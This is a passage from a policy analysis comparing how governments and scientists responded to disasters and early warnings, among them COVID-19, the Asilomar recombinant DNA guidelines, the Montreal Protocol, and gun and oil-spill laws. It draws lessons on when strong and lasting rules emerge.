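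The two explanations call for different remedies. If the virus came from a market, governments should tighten controls on the wildlife trade. If it escaped from a lab, they should restrict dangerous experiments and inspect laboratories more strictly. In principle, governments could have done both without waiting for an answer, since both dangers exist whatever happened in Wuhan. But in the United States the laboratory explanation became linked to accusations against China and American health officials, so supporting a remedy could look like taking sides in the dispute over the virus's origin.

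In May 2025, after years without significant changes to the rules, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. By then the White House had publicly endorsed the view that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Because the pause was an executive order, it didn't need approval from Congress, and a later president can revoke it without that approval.

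### How vaccines became partisan

Trump's first administration paid for much of the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines, and Biden's administration distributed most of them. Both parties could have claimed credit for the vaccines, but attitudes to vaccines, masks and closures came to follow party loyalty.

Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz (2023) found that among registered voters in Ohio and Florida, the excess death rate was 43% higher for Republicans than for Democrats after all adults could get a vaccine. The researchers had no records of who was vaccinated, so they couldn't prove that differences in vaccination caused the gap, but it was larger in counties with lower vaccination rates.

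The backlash also weakened protections that existed before the pandemic. By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws limiting the powers of public health officials, according to Kaiser Health News. Some limits on emergency powers are reasonable, since officials had closed schools and businesses for long periods on uncertain evidence, but some of these laws would make it harder to act quickly against a deadlier disease. The response scale runs from no change to stronger rules, so it has no grade for a disaster that leaves a country with weaker ones.

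### What the pandemic did improve

Vaccines are the first reason for a more favourable judgement. Researchers published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines that December. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented almost 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

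Some of the fastest vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a harmless part of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Manufacturers can adapt such a vaccine to a new virus by changing the instructions, without redesigning the whole process. Scientists working on MERS, an earlier coronavirus disease, had already found a way to stabilise the spike protein, the part of a coronavirus that most of the vaccines target, and developers used the same method in 2020.

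Countries also became better at detecting diseases. Many more laboratories can now sequence a virus's genes, and the United States monitors sewage for signs of infection, which can reveal an outbreak before people seek treatment. According to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026), Ethiopia's health minister said that major investments in laboratories, oxygen supplies and health workers after COVID-19 had improved the response to later outbreaks.

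These gains are substantial, and a count of laws and treaties would leave out most of them. The world is safer than it was in 2019 in one respect, because scientists can design a vaccine within days of seeing a new virus. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's conclusion that the world is not safer overall could still be right if other weaknesses, such as less money and less trust, outweigh this improvement.

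Knowledge of how to make mRNA vaccines will not expire as a law can, but factories, trained staff and research on new vaccines need continuing support. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the vaccines did not protect effectively against upper respiratory infections. Many scientists objected that the vaccines had prevented severe illness and death, and that no other method could produce a vaccine as quickly in the next pandemic.

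## How rules were made for recombinant DNA and the ozone layer before a disaster

Scientists and governments have sometimes acted on dangers that had no known victims. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of their own recombinant DNA experiments until they had safety rules. In 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Both sets of rules were still in force in 2026. By contrast, governments still have not finished a treaty to protect against the next pandemic, even though COVID-19 killed millions of people.

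### A postponed experiment

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms with enzymes and joining the pieces. They then put the combined molecule into a host cell, often a bacterium, which copies it each time the cell divides.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the work at a course in New York that June. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, phoned Berg to object that bacteria carrying the virus's genes might escape, spread among people and cause cancer. Berg consulted other scientists and that autumn postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson later directed the National Institutes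 of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, during the dispute that followed. The historian Yi (2025) writes that the experiments planned in Berg's laboratory both frightened and excited biologists.

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference about an enzyme that cut DNA so that the loose ends would stick to any other DNA cut the same way. Many laboratories could now join pieces of DNA, which had been slow and difficult before. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy gave the job to Berg.

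In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The eleven signatories included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose own research depended on the technique.

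Nobody had the power to enforce this pause. Every laboratory still seems to have observed it, including those of scientists who thought it unnecessary, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study written for a research institute concerned with AI risk.

### What the scientists agreed at Asilomar

From 24 to 27 February 1975, about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause and on what terms. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

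The scientists disagreed sharply about how strict the rules should be. One working group had written long, strict rules for experiments with bacteria. The group on animal viruses wrote two pages and thought existing precautions for cancer viruses would be enough for most work. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, dissented from the second group because he wanted safer hosts first. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without strict rules.

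"Biological containment", which means using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, made agreement easier. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, promoted the idea. It allowed scientists to do many experiments without a high-security laboratory, which few of them had.

Lawyers gave the scientists another incentive on the third evening by warning them that they could be sued if anyone got hurt and that government would insist on a say. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants approved it the next day with only four or five votes against, including Watson's and Cohen's.

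The main principle in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* is that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. It describes four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
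| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Limited access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates sprays |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened hosts |
| High | Work that could create a severe danger to people or the environment | Air locks, showers, treated exhaust air, thoroughly tested weakened hosts |

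The scientists also agreed to keep putting off a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Because they knew their risk estimates were partly guesses, they wanted stricter rules at the start and regular revisions as evidence came in.

### Why laboratories followed the rules

The day after the conference, an NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to regulations because NIH could revise them more easily and scientists would accept them more readily, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

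The guidelines had force because NIH paid for most of the research, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. The field was also small. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today because there are more scientists, more competition and more commercial pressure.

Scientists also feared that if they did not write their own rules, politicians would write stricter ones. On the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting on whether to ban the research at Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The city temporarily halted some of the work, then set up a review board of mostly nonscientists. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate recombinant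 DNA. None passed, partly because some legislators wanted strong penalties while others trusted scientists or local governments.

The guidelines rate a 2 on the response scale for private companies and a 4 for federally funded laboratories, because NIH could withdraw the laboratories' funding and local committees checked their work.

### Why NIH relaxed them

The danger soon looked smaller than scientists had feared. In 1977 experts at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. No experiment had caused harm. In January 1979 NIH eased the requirements for work with *E. coli*, and later relaxed other rules.

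This loosening differs from the lapse of US pandemic laws because NIH was responding to evidence and kept the committee that could tighten the rules again. Berg later said the scientists had overestimated the risks but had been sensible to be careful when they had no data, according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*.

Because the danger turned out to be small, nobody can tell how well the guidelines would have contained a serious one. Some of the weakened bacteria were hardier than scientists had believed. Grace adds that precautions that only reduce the number of escapes are worth much less when a single escape would be catastrophic. For example, better precautions might cut escapes from one a month to one every two months. That would prevent half the illness from organisms that cause stomach aches, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation,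 it would delay the disaster by only about a month.

### Scientists as judges of their own work

Critics objected at the time that scientists who wanted to do the experiments were writing the rules. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, told the Asilomar participants in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest in NIH both funding the research and policing it.

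There is some evidence of this bias. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another of the organisers, noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

On the other hand, few outsiders in 1975 understood the technique well enough to sort experiments by risk, and the scientists did restrict work they wanted to do. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, regard the first NIH guidelines as proof that scientists can regulate themselves. NIH also partly answered the objection by adding members from outside science to its committee in 1978 and later appointing a former congressman to chair it. Fredrickson had doubts about this change but came to think it had calmed the politics.

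Critics also object that the organisers excluded biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes from the conference. The historian Charles Weiner complained that they discussed "the means, not the ends" (quoted by GMWatch, 2025, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering). Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, reply that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They think a similar process for stem cell research failed because that dispute was about values.

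A wider agenda would probably have prevented the scientists at Asilomar from reaching agreement in four days. But the narrow agenda left out the danger of biological weapons. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the conference, was secretly expanding a weapons programme that used genetic engineering. Laboratory safety rules could not have stopped that programme, and the international treaty against biological weapons, which took effect a month later, did not stop it either.

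Critics also pointed out that the guidelines did not bind private firms. Grace found that companies followed them anyway, often more carefully than universities did, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid trouble. The National Library of Medicine says instead that companies complied because the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their existing powers to make them. If so, the firms' good record is weaker evidence that voluntary rules work than it seems.

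### Mirror life and the rules of 2026

In February 2025 a broader group met in California for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar. Its topics included AI, biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms into the environment, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. Campaign groups again argued that scientists should not regulate themselves.

Participants at the anniversary meeting wrote many separate appeals, called "entreaties", rather than a single set of rules, and the organisers accepted any that at least 10% of those present endorsed, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The low threshold suggests that it has become harder to get a large and varied field to agree on one text.

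Biologists have come closer to repeating Asilomar on a narrower subject, "mirror life". Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, but living things use only one. All known organisms have right-handed DNA, for example. A mirror organism would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems, viruses and predators recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium from spreading.

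In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against creating mirror organisms (CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes the reaction). Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. Several American funders have since said they will not pay for attempts to create it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. UNU, the UN's university, reports that the UN's scientific advisers consider the risks of single mirror molecules, which might make useful drugs, to be low, but those of self-replicating mirror organisms to be extremely high.

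This action comes earlier than it did at Asilomar, where scientists dealt with experiments they could already do. BBC Science Focus reports that mirror life is estimated to be 10 to 30 years away and that no group is known to be trying to make it. A ban disrupts little when nobody would have to stop work. It may get harder as related research makes the remaining steps easier, and it would have to cover many countries. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* therefore recommends that the United States work with China and avoid secrecy.

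In July 2026 the White House turned part of this informal restraint into a rule with a new policy on dangerous biological research, following the funding pause President Trump ordered in 2025. The policy bars federal money for seven kinds of experiment, including mirror life, work that could make pathogens spread more easily, and the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). An independent board, rather than the agencies that fund the research, is to review suspect projects, which addresses the objection Chargaff raised in the 1970s. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for up to five years.

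Even some scientists who want tighter control dislike the policy's vague wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of stricter rules, said the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, thinks it will scare researchers away from studying infectious diseases in general. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half relate to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The policy also doesn't cover privately funded research, which the government could restrict only with a new law. The same gap existed in 1976, but private companies now do far more of this work.

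NIH is also replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. In August 2026 it published a draft policy that would cover all biological hazards, whether or not they involve recombinant DNA, and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. The public had until 19 October to comment, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

### A theory about spray cans

In June 1974, a month before Berg's letter, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer.

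Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss caused by CFCs. The industry called the theory unproven and spent the next decade opposing broad limits. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. American consumers bought fewer spray cans, and the US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted them too.

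The alarm then faded as forecasts of ozone loss shrank. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that ozone would eventually fall by about 16%, but by 1984 its estimate was only 2% to 4%. DuPont cut back its search for CFC substitutes in the early 1980s. Sprays had been the easiest use of CFCs to give up, and other uses kept growing.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a plan for research on the ozone layer in 1977, and governments began negotiating a treaty under UNEP in 1982. They soon disagreed about limits, with each side favouring the rule that would cost it least. The United States and its allies had already largely banned CFC sprays and wanted other countries to do the same. The European Community preferred to cap production capacity, which its manufacturers were not yet fully using.

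In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed its members to cooperate on research and share information, but it did not limit CFCs. The governments also agreed to keep negotiating on limits and aimed to reach an agreement in 1987.

### The ozone hole and the industry's change of side

Two months after the Vienna conference, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from their station at Halley Bay. October ozone levels there had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s, a loss no model had predicted. Satellite images soon showed a "hole" larger than the United States, and the public took notice. By then governments had already adopted a convention and settled the host and date for the next round of talks.

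In 1987 some researchers still thought that changes in air circulation or solar activity might have caused the ozone hole. Flights through the hole that August and September found strong evidence that chlorine was the cause, but the results came out only after governments had agreed on limits. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later argued that the hole had little direct influence on the talks. The hole probably still helped by making the public and legislators take the general theory of ozone depletion more seriously.

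American manufacturers changed sides in 1986, when DuPont and the main industry association endorsed international limits. They expected the US government to act anyway, because environmental campaigners had sued it and won a deadline for a decision on CFCs. Rules in the United States alone would have hurt American firms and helped their European competitors.

The prospect of substitutes made it easier to move away from CFCs. DuPont knew which chemicals were promising and thought it could bring some to market in about five years, though it did not yet have a full range ready to sell. The substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so customers would have little reason to buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. A treaty could create a market for the substitutes, and large firms with good laboratories were likely to do well in it.

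President Reagan's government was generally hostile to regulation, and some officials opposed a strong treaty. But Secretary of State George Shultz supported one, and White House economists found that the benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would far exceed the costs. Reagan approved a strong negotiating position. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, then helped broker a compromise between the Americans, who wanted to phase out nearly all CFCs, and the Europeans, who wanted much smaller cuts.

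### A treaty built to be tightened

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century. It also froze the use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. These limits alone would not have let the ozone layer recover. The treaty worked because its members could strengthen it without starting again:

- Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence and the available substitutes at least every four years.
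- Members can speed up cuts to chemicals already on the list by a vote that binds everyone, with no need for each country to ratify the change. Adding a new chemical does require ratification.
- Members may not trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join.
- Developing countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the switch. China and India joined soon after governments agreed to create it.

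In 1990 members decided to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Every country has since joined, and together they have phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. In 2022 a UN scientific panel expected the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and by about 2040 over most of the world.

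The Montreal Protocol rates a 4, higher than the Chernobyl treaties, because its members can penalise a country that breaks the rules. When Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline, the other members restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals, while other governments helped pay to close its factories. Independent measurements also make cheating hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery.

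### When rules can come before the harm

Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer prove that strong and lasting rules are possible without casualties, a point that some people use to argue that AI policy need not wait for a disaster. Both cases had advantages that made early action easier:

- Respected specialists raised the alarm and could explain how the harm would happen.
- The danger came from a fairly small number of laboratories or manufacturers.
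- An existing institution, NIH or UNEP, could organise the response.
- The people who had to obey the rules feared something worse, such as harsh laws or rules that applied only to them.
- Most of the benefits could continue, because scientists could resume their experiments with precautions and manufacturers could develop substitutes.
- The rules could change with the evidence. NIH loosened its guidelines, while governments tightened the Montreal Protocol.

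Two successes are too few to show which of these conditions are essential, and early warnings that led nowhere are easier to forget. AI Impacts describes one such warning in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Around 2005, some researchers asked colleagues to stop sending messages into space until they had discussed whether this might attract hostile aliens. In 2007, a committee drafted principles that would have left the decision to an international body, but the field never adopted them. The field had no regulator, and its members did not agree that the danger was real.

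Climate change is a more important counterexample. In 1992, governments copied the ozone model by adopting a general convention and leaving limits for later. They also had scientific panels and a UN process. But greenhouse gases come from almost every part of the economy, and replacing fossil fuels was far more expensive than replacing CFCs. Global emissions kept rising for decades.

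## What separated strong and lasting responses from weak ones

Similar disasters have led to strong rules in one place and almost none in another, so the damage alone can't explain the response. Strong rules usually followed when a remedy already existed and the people who could have blocked it had reason to fear a worse alternative. Whether the rules lasted depended more on who paid for them, who defended them, and whether they stayed in force when legislators did nothing.

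### Port Arthur and Sandy Hook

On 28 April 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania, Australia. Twelve days later, Australia's national, state and territory governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and to license gun owners and register guns nationwide. On 14 December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Four months later, the US Senate rejected a proposal to require background checks for more gun sales.

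Most people in both the United States and Australia wanted stricter gun rules. Pew Research Center's *Chart of the Week* (2013) reports that majorities of Americans favoured several proposals for such rules just after Sandy Hook. *The campaign for gun control*, an account from inside the Australian movement, reports that about 90% of people polled in Sydney and Melbourne in 1991 wanted to ban semi-automatic guns. Australia still had no national ban five years later.

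Australian politicians had tried repeatedly to agree on gun control, which was on the agenda at 20 of 29 meetings of the country's police ministers. A national summit in December 1987 failed, mainly because Tasmania and Queensland objected. The premier of New South Wales walked out, saying that it would take a massacre in Tasmania to change the law.

These failures had produced a plan that the government could later use. Alpers and Ghazarian (2019), in *The 'perfect storm' of gun control*, describe how officials working for the police ministers had drawn on 11 earlier reviews that recommended much the same measures. After Port Arthur, one of those officials, Daryl Smeaton, spent a day and a half going through the options with the prime minister's staff, and they took their proposals straight from the existing plan. When Prime Minister Howard (1996) announced the agreement, he called it "an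 historic moment in a long debate".

Australia's constitution leaves gun law to the states, so Howard needed their agreement to carry out his plan. He let it be known that if any state refused, he would hold a referendum to take away its power over guns, and he was sure he would win. Opponents of the new laws had no major party to turn to, because Howard led the conservative coalition that many gun owners had just voted for, and the leaders of two other parties had gone with him to Port Arthur three days after the shooting. About 60,000 opponents marched in Melbourne that June, but the last reluctant governments had given in by late July.

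In the United States, the Senate's rules let a minority block the bill to widen background checks on gun sales. ProPublica records 54 votes for it and 46 against, but it needed 60. Only four Republicans voted for it, and five Democrats voted against it. PBS NewsHour's *Senate Blocks Expanded Gun Sale Background Checks* (2013) notes that families of the victims had appealed to senators in person. Even if a simple majority had been enough in the Senate, the bill might have failed in the House, which Republicans controlled.

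Americans also disagreed about what caused such shootings. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed violent games, careless parents and poorly funded schools as well as guns. Congress toughened penalties and funded school security, which it could do easily. DeLeo and colleagues add that on a divisive issue, each side may fill the debate with its own account of the problem to crowd out the other's.

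### What happens in US states after a mass shooting

*The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) used data on US state legislation from 1989 to 2014 to compare states that had just had a mass shooting with states that had not. In the year after a shooting, legislators in the affected state introduced about 15% more gun bills. The effect on enacted laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. Under Republicans, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled. Under Democrats, the study found no significant change.

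A mass shooting reliably puts guns on the legislative agenda, but legislators use the opportunity to pursue what they already wanted. Many Republicans sincerely believe that armed citizens can stop an attacker, so they see looser gun laws as a remedy.

The study may miss part of the effect of the most famous shootings. Sandy Hook shocked the whole country, so a comparison between Connecticut and other states would not capture laws that the shooting prompted everywhere. NCJA's *States more active than Congress in enacting new gun controls*, published by an association of criminal justice officials, reports that nine states and Washington, D.C., passed more than 40 gun-control laws in 2013. Using RAND data, it counts 165 state laws since Sandy Hook that restricted gun rights and 39 that expanded them.

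That seems to contradict Pew Research Center's finding that most new state laws in the first year loosened restrictions. The two counts cover different periods and probably include different kinds of law. Both are consistent with state laws diverging, since NCJA found that the restrictive laws came mostly from states run by Democrats.

### Australia thirty years later

A second attack in Australia shows how much depended on the politics of 1996. On 14 December 2025, gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. National and state leaders met the next day and promised stronger gun laws. In a poll that month, 82% of Australians supported limiting how many guns one person can own, according to *Firearms Amendment Bill 2026*, a briefing for the Victorian parliament (Tonkin, 2026).

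After the Bondi shooting, Australia's national parliament passed a law in January 2026 that tightened gun import rules and background checks and allowed a new gun buyback. It passed 96 to 45 without the opposition coalition's support, according to KSL's *Australia passes tougher laws on guns, hate crimes after Bondi shooting*. States and territories then responded differently. Victoria refused to limit the number of guns per owner, although its own review had recommended a limit. Victoria, Queensland and the Northern Territory declined to join the buyback as planned, while Western Australia had already run its own and collected 83,764 guns.

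The Australian Capital Territory signed up to the federal firearms buyback in August, according to SBS News' *ACT signs on to federal firearms buyback scheme* (2026). The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) reports that in late October New South Wales was still the only state to have done so.

Money was one obstacle. In 1996 the national government paid for the buyback with a single tax levy that cost the average taxpayer A$15. In 2026 it asked the states to share the cost, and Victoria said the national government should pay for everything. The earlier reform may also have made the new one harder, because Australia had already banned the weapons that were politically easiest to ban. The remaining step was to limit guns that farmers and hunters could lawfully own.

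### Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon

Congress had argued over oil spills for fourteen years when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989. A central dispute was whether a federal law should override state laws that made polluters pay without limit. After the spill, the House and Senate sided with the states and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 with no votes against the final bill. The act required double hulls, made companies plan for large spills, and raised the amount they could owe for damage.

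The spill changed who argued in public. Birkland found that environmental groups testified to Congress more often afterwards and mentioned particular spills by name, while oil companies testified less often and preferred to discuss spills in general. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the nuclear industry had testified readily and presented the accident as proof that backup systems worked. That was easier to do because there were no pictures of dying animals. More tanker accidents off California and Texas in 1990 kept oil spills in the news while Congress finished the bill.

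On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. Oil escaped from BP's well for 87 days. A court later put the spill at about 134 million gallons, more than ten times the size of the *Exxon Valdez* spill. As in other cases, legislators found repair easier than prevention. The House passed an offshore safety bill that July, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2012, Congress did pass a law that sent most of the fines from the spill to the Gulf states for restoration.

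The Interior Department acted without Congress. The agency that supervised offshore drilling had also collected the government's oil revenue, which gave it a reason to keep companies drilling. The department broke up the agency and created a separate safety bureau in 2011. It also made companies adopt safety management programmes that had been voluntary, and in 2016 issued stricter rules on preventing blowouts.

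Both responses therefore rate a 4 on the response scale, but the double-hull requirement has lasted better. It is in a statute, and Congress has not changed it. The Trump administration loosened the blowout rules in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them in 2023.

Several differences could explain why Congress acted after one spill and not the other. In 1989 Congress already had bills it had debated for years, and the idea of a second hull was easy to understand. The Deepwater Horizon disaster had several technical causes a mile underwater, and legislators had to write much of their bill in the weeks after it. The parties were also further apart by 2010. Dependence on oil jobs is a weaker explanation, since Alaska depended on them as much as Louisiana did. Congress may also have felt less need to act because the Interior Department already had.

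### The main cases side by side

The table gives each case's most relevant response. "Cause agreed" means the people deciding on a response broadly agreed about where the danger came from. "Existing body" names an organisation that could have led the response. The entries on remedies and opposition are rough judgements.

| Case | Harm | Cause agreed | Remedy ready | Existing body | Organised opposition | Harm across borders | Grade | Lasted ten years | Aim |
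|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza (US response) | About 50 million deaths worldwide | No | No | Public Health Service | Weak | Yes | 1 | No | – |
| Recombinant DNA (federally funded laboratories) | None | Partly | Partly | NIH | Weak | No | 4 | Yes | Good |
| Three Mile Island (NRC rules) | None detected | Yes | Partly | NRC | Weak | No | 4 | Yes | Good |
| Chernobyl (1986 treaties) | 30 early deaths, thousands of cancers expected | Yes | Yes | IAEA | Weak | Yes | 3 | Yes | Mixed |
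| Ozone layer (Montreal Protocol) | No known victims | Partly | Partly | UNEP | Strong, then split | Yes | 4 | Yes | Good |
| *Exxon Valdez* (1990 act) | About 11 million gallons of oil | Yes | Yes | Coast Guard | Strong, then weaker | No | 4 | Yes | Good |
| Port Arthur (national agreement) | 35 deaths | Yes | Yes | Police ministers' council | Strong | No | 4 | Yes | Good |
| September 11 (airport security) | Nearly 3,000 deaths | Yes | Yes | FAA | Strong, then weaker | No | 4 | Yes | Good |
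| Deepwater Horizon (agency rules) | 11 deaths, about 134 million gallons of oil | Yes | Partly | Interior Department | Strong | No | 4 | Partly | Good |
| Sandy Hook (Congress) | 26 deaths | Disputed | Yes | FBI background checks | Strong | No | 1 | – | – |
| COVID-19 (Pandemic Agreement) | About 22 million deaths | Disputed | Partly | WHO | Strong | Yes | 2 | Too early | Good |

The Chernobyl treaties were only partly well targeted because they addressed secrecy and emergency help, which were real problems, but didn't require changes to the reactors.

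These eleven cases can't show how often warning shots lead to reform, because all of them are famous and historians remember successes more readily than failures. It is therefore unsurprising that eight of the eleven score a 3 or 4. The cases are also too few to show how much each factor matters, since six factors that are each either present or absent can combine in 64 ways.

Hindsight affects the entries too, because any remedy looks "ready" once a government has adopted it. The cases also influenced one another. For example, guidelines that followed Three Mile Island helped negotiators after Chernobyl. A small set of cases can still disprove a simple rule, because one clear exception is enough to show that a factor does not always work, or that governments can sometimes do without it.

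### How well each factor predicts the response

The amount of harm is a poor predictor of a strong and lasting response. The 1918 influenza killed more people than all the other cases combined, yet the US government did almost nothing lasting about it. Recombinant DNA research harmed nobody and still led to enforced rules. Nohrstedt and colleagues found a similar pattern for natural disasters in 85 countries. However, a shocking enough event can weaken opponents who had blocked new rules for years, as September 11 did.

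Agreement on the cause looks like the best predictor of a strong response, because it was missing in all three weak cases and at least partly present in all eight strong ones, but disagreement over the cause may itself be partly a result of political opposition. After Sandy Hook, everyone knew who had fired the gun, and people argued over what had made the shooting possible. Australians also argued about violent films and mental illness after Port Arthur, but no major party used those arguments to stop the gun laws. The ozone case also counts against this factor, since governments agreed to cut CFCs before scientists had published proof of what caused the ozone hole.

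Every strong response started with at least some remedy already available, which suggests that having one matters a great deal, but it does not guarantee success. The background check bill of 2013 extended a system the FBI was already running but still failed. Proposals for better airport security had been available for a decade before September 11.

Every one of these cases had an existing body, so having one can't explain the differences between them. The body's powers seem to matter more. The NRC, NIH and the Interior Department could all use existing powers to impose rules or withhold money, while WHO can only draft an agreement and wait for governments to accept it. But Australia's police ministers had no power to bind anyone either, and their meeting produced some of the strictest gun laws in the world.

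Weak opposition is not enough to produce a strong and lasting response. Almost nobody was campaigning against better public health at the time of the 1918 influenza, yet the response was weak. Strong opposition can also give way when the alternative looks worse. DuPont opposed limits on CFCs for a decade, then supported a treaty when it expected US rules that would apply only to American firms. Reluctant Australian states faced a referendum. Biologists worried about what Congress might do if they did not write their own rules, and nuclear utilities worried that another company's accident would ruin them all.

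The senators who blocked background checks faced no comparable threat, and many had more to fear from voters who opposed gun control. Politicians can overestimate the influence of such voters. After the Labor Party lost 20 seats and power in New South Wales in 1988, its leaders blamed its gun laws and avoided the subject for years. Yet one analyst quoted in *The campaign for gun control* thought guns could account for at most five of those losses. In a national poll in June 1996, only 4% of Australians said they would vote against a candidate because a gun group told them to.

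A threat is also unnecessary when a rule costs governments very little, as with the 1986 treaties.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

Harm across borders makes no difference to most of the domestic responses, but it could matter for treaties. Some writers on AI policy have suggested that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions hold:

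- An institution with technical knowledge and diplomatic standing already exists.
- The cause of the event is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' political interests point the same way.
- A workable solution is available.

The Chernobyl treaties met all five conditions. Three Mile Island did no harm across borders, and governments responded with voluntary guidelines. SARS, which led to the health regulations of 2005, also fits. WHO already existed, scientists identified the virus within months, the disease had spread to many countries, and a revision of the rules was already under way.

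COVID-19 harmed every country, and an institution existed to respond to it, but the Pandemic Agreement has still not taken effect. The list can explain this, because governments disagreed about the origin of the virus, who should share what, and how to bind vaccine companies. The dispute over samples and vaccines is the one that has held up the agreement, and it would probably continue even if scientists proved where the virus came from.

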